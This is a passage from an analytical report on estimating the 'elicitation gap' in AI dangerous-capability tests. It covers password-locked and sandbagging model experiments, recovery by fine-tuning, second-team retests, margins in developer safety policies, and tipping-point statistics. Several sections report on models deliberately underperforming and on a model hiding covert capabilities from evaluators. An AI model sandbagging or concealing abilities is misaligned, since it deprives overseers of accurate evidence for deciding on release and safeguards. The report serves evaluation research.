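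Recovery was incomplete in two cases that matter for dangerous capabilities. The models' explanations of coding mistakes never became as good as they were with the password, probably because the models could not imitate the demonstrations well. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models improved but often remained far below their best. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, this second result weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

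They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability on the two coding tasks, but only if the locked model's first answers were good enough. On maths, the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The same could happen on a very hard dangerous task, where experts may also be unable to write a good demonstration.

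Hofstätter and colleagues then made the lock harder to bypass with a technique called circuit breaking, which trained the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to change when the password was absent. On multiple-choice questions about weapons, prompting still recovered the hidden ability. On a programming test, prompting and directly adjusting the model's internal activity both failed, and only further training worked, either on the task itself or to stop refusals. Testers who had relied on prompts would have recorded a low score on the programming test, with no sign that the model could do better.

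Training against refusals does not seem to work in every case. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) locked a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Neither this kind of training nor demonstrations from tasks on which the model was not underperforming recovered the hidden performance, but a single correct demonstration from the test itself recovered all of it. Redwood's premise about matching the training tasks to the test tasks therefore matters in practice.

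Taylor and colleagues also found that fine-tuning sometimes improved ordinary models that had no hidden ability, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model was underperforming before. This hardly matters for a capability threshold if the reference actor can fine-tune the model too, because the actor would get the same improvement.

### Planted and natural abilities

A planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one. The lock can be a simple rule about a password, which a little training removes, whereas a natural failure may depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained each locked model to do its task well whenever the password was present, which may have kept the good behaviour unusually easy to recover. The locked models' weak answers were attempts to imitate the good ones, so reinforcement learning had a starting point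 it could improve.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested one of these concerns with very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some models from the beginning of training and others after the models had learned the task. The models locked from the beginning took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small.

A planted ability can also be harder to recover. Circuit breaking is meant to resist elicitation, while many natural failures have ordinary causes that are easy to fix. In the spreadsheet example, the model needed only a command line and an instruction to check its work. These might not help a locked model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still uses both kinds of artificial lock, and presents the extra resistance from circuit breaking as an assumption.

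An evaluator therefore can't use the recovery rate from a password-locked model to correct a real model's score. Dividing a score of 20% by a recovery rate of 90% would give 22%, but nobody knows whether 90% applies to the real model. The locked model's score with the password may not be its true limit either. As Redwood points out, such an experiment can show only whether elicitation restores performance the researchers have already seen.

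These experiments also leave out a large part of the gap, because Greenblatt and colleagues designed them to find abilities that a prompt could reveal, not the gains from tools, scaffolding or extensive fine-tuning. Testers could recover every locked ability and still miss an improvement as large as Naptime's. Locked models are better suited to rejecting a bad method. If a method cannot find an ability that researchers know is there, its low scores are poor evidence that a real model lacks the ability.

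### A second team

Having new people repeat the tests is a more direct way to find out what the first testers missed. Petrov and Volkov cite two cases in which a later team got much better performance from AI models than the first team had reported: Glazunov and Brand's retest of CyberSecEval 2, and Turtayev and colleagues' five weeks of work on hacking puzzles.

The size of the elicitation gap depends on what the evaluator compares. On CyberSecEval 2's memory corruption tests, the headline score rose from 24% originally to 76% with Naptime, a gap of 52 points. But Glazunov and Brand allowed 20 attempts, and the original prompt scored 42% with that many, which narrows the gap to 34 points. Removing an easy shortcut reduces it to 23 points. An attacker can try 20 times, so the gap should include the effect of extra attempts if the first testers didn't allow them, but it should exclude the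 effect of the shortcut, which is a fault in the test.

The estimate also has random error of its own. In the running example, the first team saw 40 successes in 200 runs, or 20%. Suppose a second team gets 28% in another 200. The estimated gap is 8 points, and its standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.28 × 0.72/200) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 16 points. With only 200 runs per team, a gap large enough to change the verdict could be hard to tell apart from no gap at all.

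Competitions bring in many teams at once. For one contest of 20 puzzles, Petrov and Volkov chose a difficulty at which they expected Palisade's earlier agent, React&Plan, to solve about half. It solved 14, while four of the seven AI entries solved 19, a difference of 25 percentage points. The organisers spent $7,500 on prizes, though the entrants also contributed hundreds of hours of their own time. Petrov and Volkov suggest that AI developers could use such contests to check their internal tests.

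The 25 points are only a rough estimate of an elicitation gap. The contest compared whole agents, so some of the difference may come from the models inside them. Picking the best of several entries also favours lucky ones. But nobody could score above 20, and some of the most capable teams stayed away. Petrov and Volkov invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, although one startup joined uninvited. A criminal group with a good method has even less reason to take part.

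If a second team fails to beat the first, that is some evidence of a small gap. The evidence is much stronger if the second team had more time, used different tools and worked independently. Two teams that start from the same open-source scaffold may both miss the same thing.

Outsiders can also review a developer's conclusion without rerunning the tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined public and private evidence about models that Anthropic had in July 2026. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. Such a review can cast doubt on a conclusion, but it doesn't measure how much a better setup would raise the score.

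### Old models and later methods

Evaluators can also wait a year or two and test the same model again with newer methods. If the weights have not changed, a higher score must come from the new setup, luck or a fault in the test. Any gain from the new setup is a lower bound on how much the first testers missed, because better methods may come later.

Suppose the model in the running example scored 20% at release, and two years later a new team gets 32% from the same weights. Some of the extra 12 points may depend on techniques that did not exist at release. To find out how many, the team reruns the test using only tools available at release and gets 26%. The original testers therefore missed 6 points they could have found, and later inventions added 6 more. If the threshold is 30%, the model was correctly judged to be below it at release but is above it two years later. If the weights are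 public, the developer can do little about it.

Even the 26% may be slightly unfair to the original testers, because the new team knows which old techniques turned out to work.

Most published results of this kind seem to be one-off cases, such as Naptime, rather than regular retests of a fixed group of models. Regular retests would need continued access to old models, which is easiest when the weights are downloadable. The tasks would also have to stay private, since an agent with internet access might otherwise find the answers.

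Applying an older model's elicitation gap to a newer model requires predicting how the gap changes, and the evidence on that is mixed. On ordinary programming tests, newer models seem to depend less on the choice of scaffold. But on hacking tasks, a small token budget can hide more of a newer model's ability than an older one's. A correction based on GPT-4 could therefore be too large for a programming test and too small for a hacking test.

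### Extrapolating from cheap runs

Testers who can't afford a large token budget may try to predict its effect from smaller ones. Completed runs provide some of the information they need. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used runs with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens to simulate the success rate at a range of budgets. In one set of results, the success rate began to level off after about 150,000 tokens. In another, it had barely reached 5% at that point, so testers who had stopped there would have had very little to extrapolate from.

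Testers can cut completed runs short to see how a smaller budget would have affected the score. To estimate the effect of a larger budget, they have to assume that the curve of score against budget keeps its shape, and it often doesn't.

Predicting the effect of extra attempts is also difficult, even if the attempts are independent. For one task, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The expected share of tasks solved is the average of this chance over all the tasks, which can't be calculated from the average single-attempt success rate alone. For tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so its average success rate was roughly 50%. Ten attempts would solve 99.9% of the tasks if each had a 50% chance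 of success, but only about two-thirds with the pattern METR found.

Tasks that the agent never solves cause the opposite problem. If the chance of success is 0.3% per attempt, 100 attempts will all fail about 74% of the time, and the task will look impossible. But at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. An attacker who can automate the attempts and recognise a success might find making 1,000 attempts worthwhile.

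*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to check such forecasts. It uses between 1 and 100 attempts per problem to predict success over 10 to 1,000 attempts, then compares the predictions with results the forecaster has not seen, drawn from 10,000 attempts per problem. The sceptic's objection does not apply here, because researchers can measure the right answer by running the extra attempts.

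Forecasts that ignore the token budget can be badly wrong. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) compares several predictions with actual results on 1,387 questions. At a budget of 128 tokens, a simple forecast that ignored the budget predicted 15.8% success on one attempt, but the actual rate was 0.14%. A forecast that modelled the effect of the budget predicted 1.1%, and adjusting it with separate calibration data lowered this to 0.66%. Even the best forecast was almost five times too high, though it was off by only half a percentage point. These errors overstated the models' capability, so extrapolation doesn't always err towards a false pass.

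Even an accurate curve can predict only what running the testers' own scaffold for longer, say to 50 million tokens, would add. It can't predict the gain from a debugger or a better way of remembering earlier work.

### The newest models

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models that are now old. Greenblatt and colleagues used small models from 2024 or earlier, Taylor and colleagues used Llama 3.3, and Petrov and Volkov's contests took place in March 2025. No published experiment appears to have validated any of the four methods on the leading models of 2026.

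METR's rerun of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a larger token budget is perhaps the closest thing to a test of extrapolation. It gives reason for caution, because the gain expected from the rising curve barely appeared. McFadyen and colleagues tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they measured the effect of larger budgets directly instead of extrapolating. Their results give a lower bound on the part of the gap due to the token budget.

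In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, who considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

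Such tasks also make the elicitation gap harder to estimate. A second team trying to get better evaluation designs from the models needs researchers to read every new attempt, so it can't quickly test hundreds of setups. Reinforcement learning also works less well without a quick and reliable way to recognise a good answer. A score of zero useful designs could mean that the models lack judgement, or that nobody has yet found a good way to prompt them for this kind of work.

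Even on tasks that a computer can score, the choice of statistical method now matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models. Fixing it lowered those horizons by up to 20%, but had a smaller effect on earlier models. If one team reported a horizon of 8 hours using the corrected method and another reported 10 hours using the old one, the difference might have nothing to do with elicitation.

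Evaluators are also short of time. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to test a model's time horizon. If evaluators hired outside teams for a month, as in the example with five pairs of engineers, the developer might release the model before the teams finished.

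## What correction factors and margins have been proposed?

A developer that must decide whether to release a model before anyone has measured the elicitation gap can still allow for it. Proposals so far do this in four ways: adding a margin to the measured score, lowering the threshold, testing early enough that a model can improve before the next test without crossing the threshold, and counting easily fixed failures as successes.

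In the running example, 40 successes in 200 runs gave a score of 20% with an upper limit of 24.7%, against a threshold of 30%. In METR's 2024 experiment, better scaffolds raised GPT-4's success rate by 8 points. If the developer adds 8 points to allow for under-elicitation, the upper limit becomes 32.7%, and the model no longer passes. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the 8 points, which come from a different model and different tasks.

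Lowering the threshold from 30% to 22% has the same effect, because 24.7% is above 22%. Google DeepMind similarly sets its "alert thresholds" below the level of ability that concerns it. A developer can set a lower threshold before it sees any scores, which makes it harder to change the rule to suit the results. But an adjusted score is easier for outsiders to criticise, because they can see how large a gap the developer assumed.

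### METR's 2024 scheme

The most detailed public proposal is still the one METR published in 2024. It starts with practice tasks, on which testers improve the agent and sort its remaining failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures, such as refusals and crashed runs, have an easy fix that works on nearly every other task too. An attentive person with no expert knowledge could spot them.
- "Real" failures, such as struggling to use information from earlier in a task, have no obvious fix.
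- Trade-offs have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble elsewhere. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but if the testers tell it to check less, it may make more mistakes on other tasks.

The testers continue until they have dealt with every spurious failure they can find and all the other major types of failure. They may also stop if new causes keep appearing after they have dealt with the five most important ones.

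Testers then run the agent on the test tasks. If they find a spurious failure, they can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. METR lets testers either treat trade-offs as spurious failures or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks and count any that remain as failures.

Suppose the 160 failures in the running test consist of 12 spurious ones, 18 trade-offs and 130 real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 52 out of 200, or 26%. The upper limit is then 31.1%, so the model doesn't pass. If the testers also count the trade-offs as successes, the score is 35%, which is above the threshold even without an interval. The score therefore depends heavily on how the testers treat those 18 runs. METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts to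 check the testers' classifications.

Next, the testers combine the results into a single score and adjust it for what might happen later, given the developer's plans. A developer that wants to publish the model's weights has to consider how much other people could improve the model by fine-tuning it, and one that wants to train a larger version has to consider what that version could do. METR offered no general formula for the adjustment, only its own rough measurements of elicitation gaps and the suggestion that others run similar experiments.

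The developer compares the adjusted score with a threshold. METR did not think it could defend a full set of thresholds, but it gave one "very conservative" figure. It considered a substantial risk of catastrophe (more than 0.1%) unlikely if the measured time horizon was below one hour, even if the developer later scaled the model up fourfold. This figure is of little use for today's leading models. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, although METR now calculates the horizon differently.

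Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and believe their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team later checks these declarations by trying to beat the score, or the evaluators compare their projection with the model's later performance. If they had adjusted the running test's score to 28% and another team later got 33%, their margin would have been 5 points too small.

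### Room for growth between tests

AI companies first wrote margins into their policies as rules about when to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods). It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the period to six months.

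The testing interval determines how large a margin the developer needs. If each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points to the score, a fourfold increase adds 10 points and a sixfold increase about 13. To be sure of catching a model before it passes 30%, the developer would have to set the alarm at 20% if it tests after every fourfold increase, or at 17% if it tests after every sixfold increase. The model in the running test scored 20%, so it would trigger the alarm in both cases.

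The developer can't count the same points toward both weak elicitation and growth between tests, though. If the testers have already missed 8 points through weak elicitation and expect 10 points of growth before the next test, they need a margin of 18 points and should raise the alarm at 12%. The intervals between tests in the early policies were also small compared with some elicitation gains. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so a single one could exceed Anthropic's fourfold interval without any further training.

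Later policies rely less on fixed multiples. In a 2025 revision, Google DeepMind said its alert thresholds should flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If rapid progress made the buffer inadequate, it could test more often or move the alert threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, centers on Risk Reports, in which the company makes its case for how much danger its models pose. These come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

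A small margin could decide whether Anthropic's models have reached its threshold for automated AI research, which is "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the pace before AI sped up the work. In August 2026 Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of its report. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

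METR's own analysis, based on an index of many benchmarks, gave a factor of about 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A developer required to show that the upper end of the interval was below 2 could not have concluded that the models were under the threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low. A crossed threshold would have been consistent with that, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger is serious.

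OpenAI deals with the gap mainly by warning about it. It states in its Preparedness Framework that elicitation gives a lower bound, and it has said in the reports it publishes with new models that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out abilities its tests did not find. These warnings give the direction of the error but not its possible size, so a reader who sees a score 5 points below one of OpenAI's indicators can't tell whether that margin is enough.

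### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to making a margin a legal requirement. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

Signatories have to define the levels of risk they will accept and include an "appropriate" safety margin. In choosing the margin, they have to consider how the model might improve after the assessment, how reliable the assessment is and how well the safeguards work. The code lists under-elicitation as one reason an assessment might be unreliable, and also lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration.

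The code has separate rules for elicitation. Evaluators must use methods that are at least state of the art, match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve, and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms.

But the code gives no number for the margin. In the running test, a 2-point margin would raise the upper limit to 26.7%, which would pass, while an 8-point margin would raise it too far to pass. A company could argue that either was appropriate, and the EU's AI Office would need some evidence about the size of the gap to judge the argument.

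### Points, compute, task length and months

Two evaluators who agree on the size of a gap in one test may still choose very different margins for another, because they can express the gap in different units. They might describe the same gap as 10 percentage points, a doubling of the time horizon, a fourfold increase in training compute or a few months of progress.

To compare these, suppose a model's odds of success on a task equal its time horizon divided by the task's length. It then succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and doubling the horizon doubles the odds. The table shows how two margins change different scores.

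| Measured score | Add 10 points | Double the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 2% |
| 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 100% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99.5% |

The choice of unit makes little difference in the middle of the range, but near the ends it can determine whether a model is judged to cross the threshold. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 5% success on complete attacks, because even rare successes would be dangerous, and the model scores 1%. Adding 10 percentage points raises the score to 11%, well over the threshold, while doubling the model's time horizon leaves it well under.

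Neither margin is safe at low scores. In Glazunov and Brand's tests of GPT-4 Turbo, better tools raised the one-attempt score on buffer overflow tasks from 0.02 to 0.71, a gain of 69 percentage points and a 120-fold increase in the odds of success. Multiplying also fails when the model never succeeds, because a score or odds of zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

METR thinks that a rise in success rate from 0% to 10% should usually count for more than a rise from 70% to 80%, and admits that its 2024 scoring method does not reflect this. It defends the method by saying that most of the tasks were routine, and that a model would have to chain dozens of them together. A model that succeeds at each task only 10% of the time would almost never finish the chain. Small gains near 100% also matter in such chains. If an operation has 24 steps that must all work, raising the success rate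 per step from 95% to 99% increases the chance of completing it from 29% to 79%.

METR's method also shows how one kind of margin can turn into another. It grouped tasks into seven levels, with each level's tasks taking a person about four times as long as those in the level below. If *L* is the sum of the model's success rates on the seven levels, its horizon in hours is

*H* = 4^*L*/60.

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on nearly all the shortest tasks, half of those lasting one to four hours and a tenth of the day-long ones. Its total, *L*, is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised the success rate by 20 percentage points on each of the two longer groups of tasks, *L* would rise by 0.4 and the horizon would be about 3 hours. Every 0.4 added to *L* multiplies the horizon by about 1.7, whether the model started out weak or strong.

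Training compute is hard to convert into points on a test of dangerous capabilities. Months of progress seem more intuitive, and people who follow the field often think in them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads a lead of 1.5 points on Anthropic's index of general capability as about a month of progress. But the pace of progress changes. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for METR's mostly software-based tasks.

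Under the simple model above, three months of progress at the older pace multiplies the horizon by 1.35 and raises a score of 20% to about 25%. At the newer pace, it multiplies the horizon by 1.78 and raises the score to about 31%. So a three-month buffer would put the model in the running example above the threshold only at the newer pace. These figures probably overstate how fast elicitation alone improves a model, since METR's trend compares new models with old ones and so includes gains from training.

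A developer can reduce the problem by stating the margin in the same unit as the measured gap, and by measuring the gap on tasks where the model scores about as well as on the dangerous ones. If scores are near 0%, the developer's best option may be to find easier versions of the tasks.

### When the evidence is mainly limited capability

Some verdicts have no single score to add a margin to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that much of the case depends on this claim. One limitation Anthropic lists is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

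In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect higher risk.

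If the conclusion rests mainly on limited capability, under-elicitation directly threatens it. Under-elicitation is especially hard to rule out here because a model that wanted to act covertly would have a reason to hide its capabilities. The review does not quantify this risk. It was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but made no redactions.

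METR's other reviews show that evaluators rely on other evidence when they lack a margin. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public reports of the model automating a major field, suggested that the model was not capable enough.

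Weeks of public use are a kind of elicitation experiment, with far more people trying to get good results than any developer could hire. METR said in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the same model, that it would have been less confident without this evidence. But the evidence comes only after release, so it can't help with the decision to release the model.

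By the summer, METR's tasks had become too easy to set an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, which METR (2026) ran on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. METR relied instead on the mistakes it had seen, the general trend and some information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. An 8-point correction would mean very little for a judgement of this kind, so METR would need harder tasks before applying one.

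### Are the margins arbitrary?

Most proposed margins have little evidence behind them. Anthropic did not derive its fourfold interval from measurements of how quickly dangerous abilities appear, and the 8 points used above come from an old model. A margin that is too large also causes problems.

With an 8-point margin, a model passes the running test only if it succeeds in at most 35 of 200 runs, instead of 49. If a model's true success rate is 20% in the testers' setup and attackers could do no better, the margin raises its chance of failing from about 5% to nearly 80%, and its developer may restrict a useful product needlessly. If the rate is 25% in the testers' setup but would reach 35% for a criminal group, the margin cuts the chance of a false pass from 47% to under 1%.

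Extra runs don't help against an uncorrected gap, but they are useful once a margin is in place. With 5,000 independent runs instead of 200, the harmless model would fail only about 3% of the time, and the dangerous one would still almost never pass. At $10 a run, that would cost $50,000. The margin would still restrict a harmless model with a true score of 25%, however many runs the developer paid for.

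To limit needless restrictions, METR recommends pairing a very cautious threshold for the initial test with a fairly mild first response. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would pause to build better tests instead of adding expensive safeguards straight away. METR designed its protocol to take about a month and cost less than $2 million, so a developer that ran it ten times a year would spend up to $20 million. METR acknowledges that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to get the answer it wants, so independent experts would need to examine them.

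Developers may also abandon a margin they find too burdensome. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that it had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. GovAI concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

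That is a good reason to choose a margin the developer will apply, but it doesn't justify leaving the margin unstated. A developer that publishes its margin with each verdict can find out whether it was large enough when other teams test the same model. After ten or twenty comparisons, it could base the next margin on its own record. METR suggested this kind of check in 2024, and the EU's code now directs companies to consider the accuracy of past assessments, which they can do only if someone has recorded how those assessments compared with later results.

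## How large a gap would overturn a below-threshold verdict?

A developer without a good estimate of the elicitation gap can still work out how large the gap would have to be to make its verdict wrong. Statisticians call this tipping-point analysis. They find the smallest bias that would reverse the conclusion, then judge whether the actual bias could plausibly be that large.

In the running test, the model succeeded in 40 of 200 runs, or 20%, against a threshold of 30%. The tipping gap, the smallest elicitation gap that would overturn the verdict, is therefore 10 percentage points. The student in the earlier example could add only 2 points, but the criminal group could add 15, which would be enough to overturn the verdict.

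### Smoking and lung cancer

The method comes from the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. By the late 1950s, several large studies had found that smokers were far more likely than nonsmokers to get the disease. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might be harmless, and that some people might have genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder. Researchers could not adjust the studies for these genes because they didn't know which ones to look for.

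Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (2009, first published in 1959) asked in *Smoking and lung cancer* how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the link between smoking and the disease. Ye and Zhao (2023) illustrate the argument with an imaginary hormone X in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, and the hormone alone causes the difference, it must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

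To see why, suppose 10% of nonsmokers produce the hormone. Even if lung cancer never occurred without it, smokers would have nine times the risk only if 90% of them produced it. If 20% of nonsmokers produced it, 180% of smokers would have to, which is impossible. And if people without the hormone sometimes get lung cancer too, the share of smokers who produce it must be more than nine times the share of nonsmokers who do.

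Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that nobody had found or even suggested a factor so strongly associated with lung cancer. This made Fisher's alternative much harder to believe, though it did not prove that smoking causes cancer.

Paul Rosenbaum later developed a general version for studies that match each treated person with similar untreated people. A number, Γ (gamma), describes how much hidden bias there could be. If Γ is 2, two people who look the same in the records may differ by up to a factor of two in their odds of receiving the treatment. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden bias, as in a randomised experiment. The statistician increases Γ until hidden bias and luck together could explain the result.

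*Design sensitivity in observational studies* (Rosenbaum, 2004) reports that one study of heavy smoking and lung cancer holds up until Γ is about 6, while a study of coffee and heart attacks holds up only until Γ is about 1.3. In a matched pair, a Γ of 6 means that hidden differences could make one person up to 86% likely to be the smoker, instead of 50%. For coffee the figure is 57%, so a slight hidden difference between coffee drinkers and other people could account for the whole result.

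### The E-value

A confounder has to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome, and either association may be weak. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, combine the two in a single number, the E-value. Suppose a confounder is associated with the treatment by a risk ratio of *a* and with the outcome by a risk ratio of *b*. It can then inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

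*ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1).

The E-value is the strength both associations would need, if they were equally strong, to produce the whole observed risk ratio, *RR*. Replacing *a* and *b* with *E* and setting the expression equal to *RR* gives

*E* = *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)).

In one of VanderWeele and Ding's examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The study had not adjusted for whether the mothers smoked. The E-value is

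3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9) ≈ 7.26.

Smoking would therefore have to be associated with formula feeding and with death by a factor of about seven each to explain the result away. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, it could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 1.6, leaving a ratio of at least 2.4. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the confidence limit nearest to no effect. Here that limit is 1.8, and its E-value is 3.0.

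Even a result that is very unlikely to be due to luck can be easy for a hidden bias to overturn. An association between breastfeeding and less childhood leukaemia was significant at the 0.001 level, but its E-value was only 1.8. An association with less ovarian cancer in mothers had weaker statistical support (a *p*-value of 0.006) but an E-value of 3.4. The below-threshold verdict in the running test is like the leukaemia result, because a moderate elicitation gap would explain the low score well, while luck would explain it very poorly.

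### Missing results in clinical trials

Clinical trials face a similar problem when patients drop out and nobody knows how they fared. Liublinska and Rubin, in *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays*, credit Yan, Lee and Li with introducing tipping-point analysis for these trials in 2009. The statistician considers every possible number of successes among the missing patients in each group and marks the combinations that would change the trial's conclusion. In one simulated trial, 9 treated patients and 27 untreated ones had no recorded result, which gives 10 × 28 = 280 combinations. On a grid, a staircase-shaped boundary separates the combinations that change the conclusion from those that don't.

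When a run in an AI test reaches its token budget, its result is missing. In the earlier example, 60 of the 160 failures had run out of tokens. If 20 of those 60 would have succeeded with more tokens, the model's success rate would be 30%, so the tipping point is one-third of the unfinished runs.

The economist Charles Manski proposed reporting the whole range that the data allow. With 60 unfinished runs, that range is 20% to 50%, as calculated earlier. Its width, 30 percentage points, equals the share of runs with a missing result. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that this holds in general. Manski's bounds require no assumption about why the results are missing, so they are very hard to dispute.

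Worst-case bounds are also often too wide to settle anything. Here they include the threshold, and if every one of the 160 failures could be due to weak elicitation, they run from 20% to 100%. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were so conservative. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) adds that the underlying problem shrinks only when researchers collect better data, not just a larger sample. Another 200 runs with the same token budget would leave the range about as wide, but a budget that let more runs finish would narrow it.

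*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* explains that a researcher can turn a formula for bounds into a tipping point by solving for the assumption at which the conclusion changes. The tipping point is more useful than the bounds to a developer who has to make a decision, because it narrows the dispute to whether a third of the unfinished runs would have succeeded.

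### The margin in the running test

The tipping gap of 10 points applies to the observed score, but under the rule used so far, a model passes only if its 95% upper limit is below 30%. The upper limit was 24.7%, so if the standard error stays the same, a gap of about 5.3 points would be enough to overturn the verdict.

The standard error would rise slightly with the score, so the true figure is nearer 5 points. Fifty successes in 200 runs give an upper limit just above 30%, so the model would stop passing if better elicitation turned 10 of its 160 failures (one in sixteen) into successes.

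If the observed rate remained 20%, extra runs would increase the tipping gap for the upper limit to 7.9 points with 1,000 runs and 9.1 with 5,000. The gap could never exceed 10 points, the distance from the score to the threshold. VanderWeele and Ding likewise note that the E-value for a confidence limit cannot exceed a ceiling set by the size of the effect.

Gaps of more than 5.3 points are common in the experiments described earlier. METR's better scaffolds added 8 points to GPT-4's score, and Claude Code added 9.5 to Claude Opus 4.5's score on a programming test. A gap of either size would overturn the confident verdict but would not bring the score itself to 30%. Naptime's gain of 69 points on the buffer overflow tests would do both. However, most of the differences that Liu and Han could measure precisely between modern scaffolds were within 5 points. None of these figures comes from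 the running test's own model and tasks, but they show that its upper limit has little room for error.

The same calculation works for an uplift trial. In Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, an AI group needed an average score of 70% to reach the ratio of 2.8, so the tipping gaps were 7 points for Claude Opus 4 and 28 for Claude Sonnet 4. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, novices scored 18 and 24 points below the best model on two of the tests. The tasks were different, but a shortfall of that size would have overturned a pass for Opus 4 and come close to overturning the one for Sonnet 4.

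### How many extra tokens would close the margin

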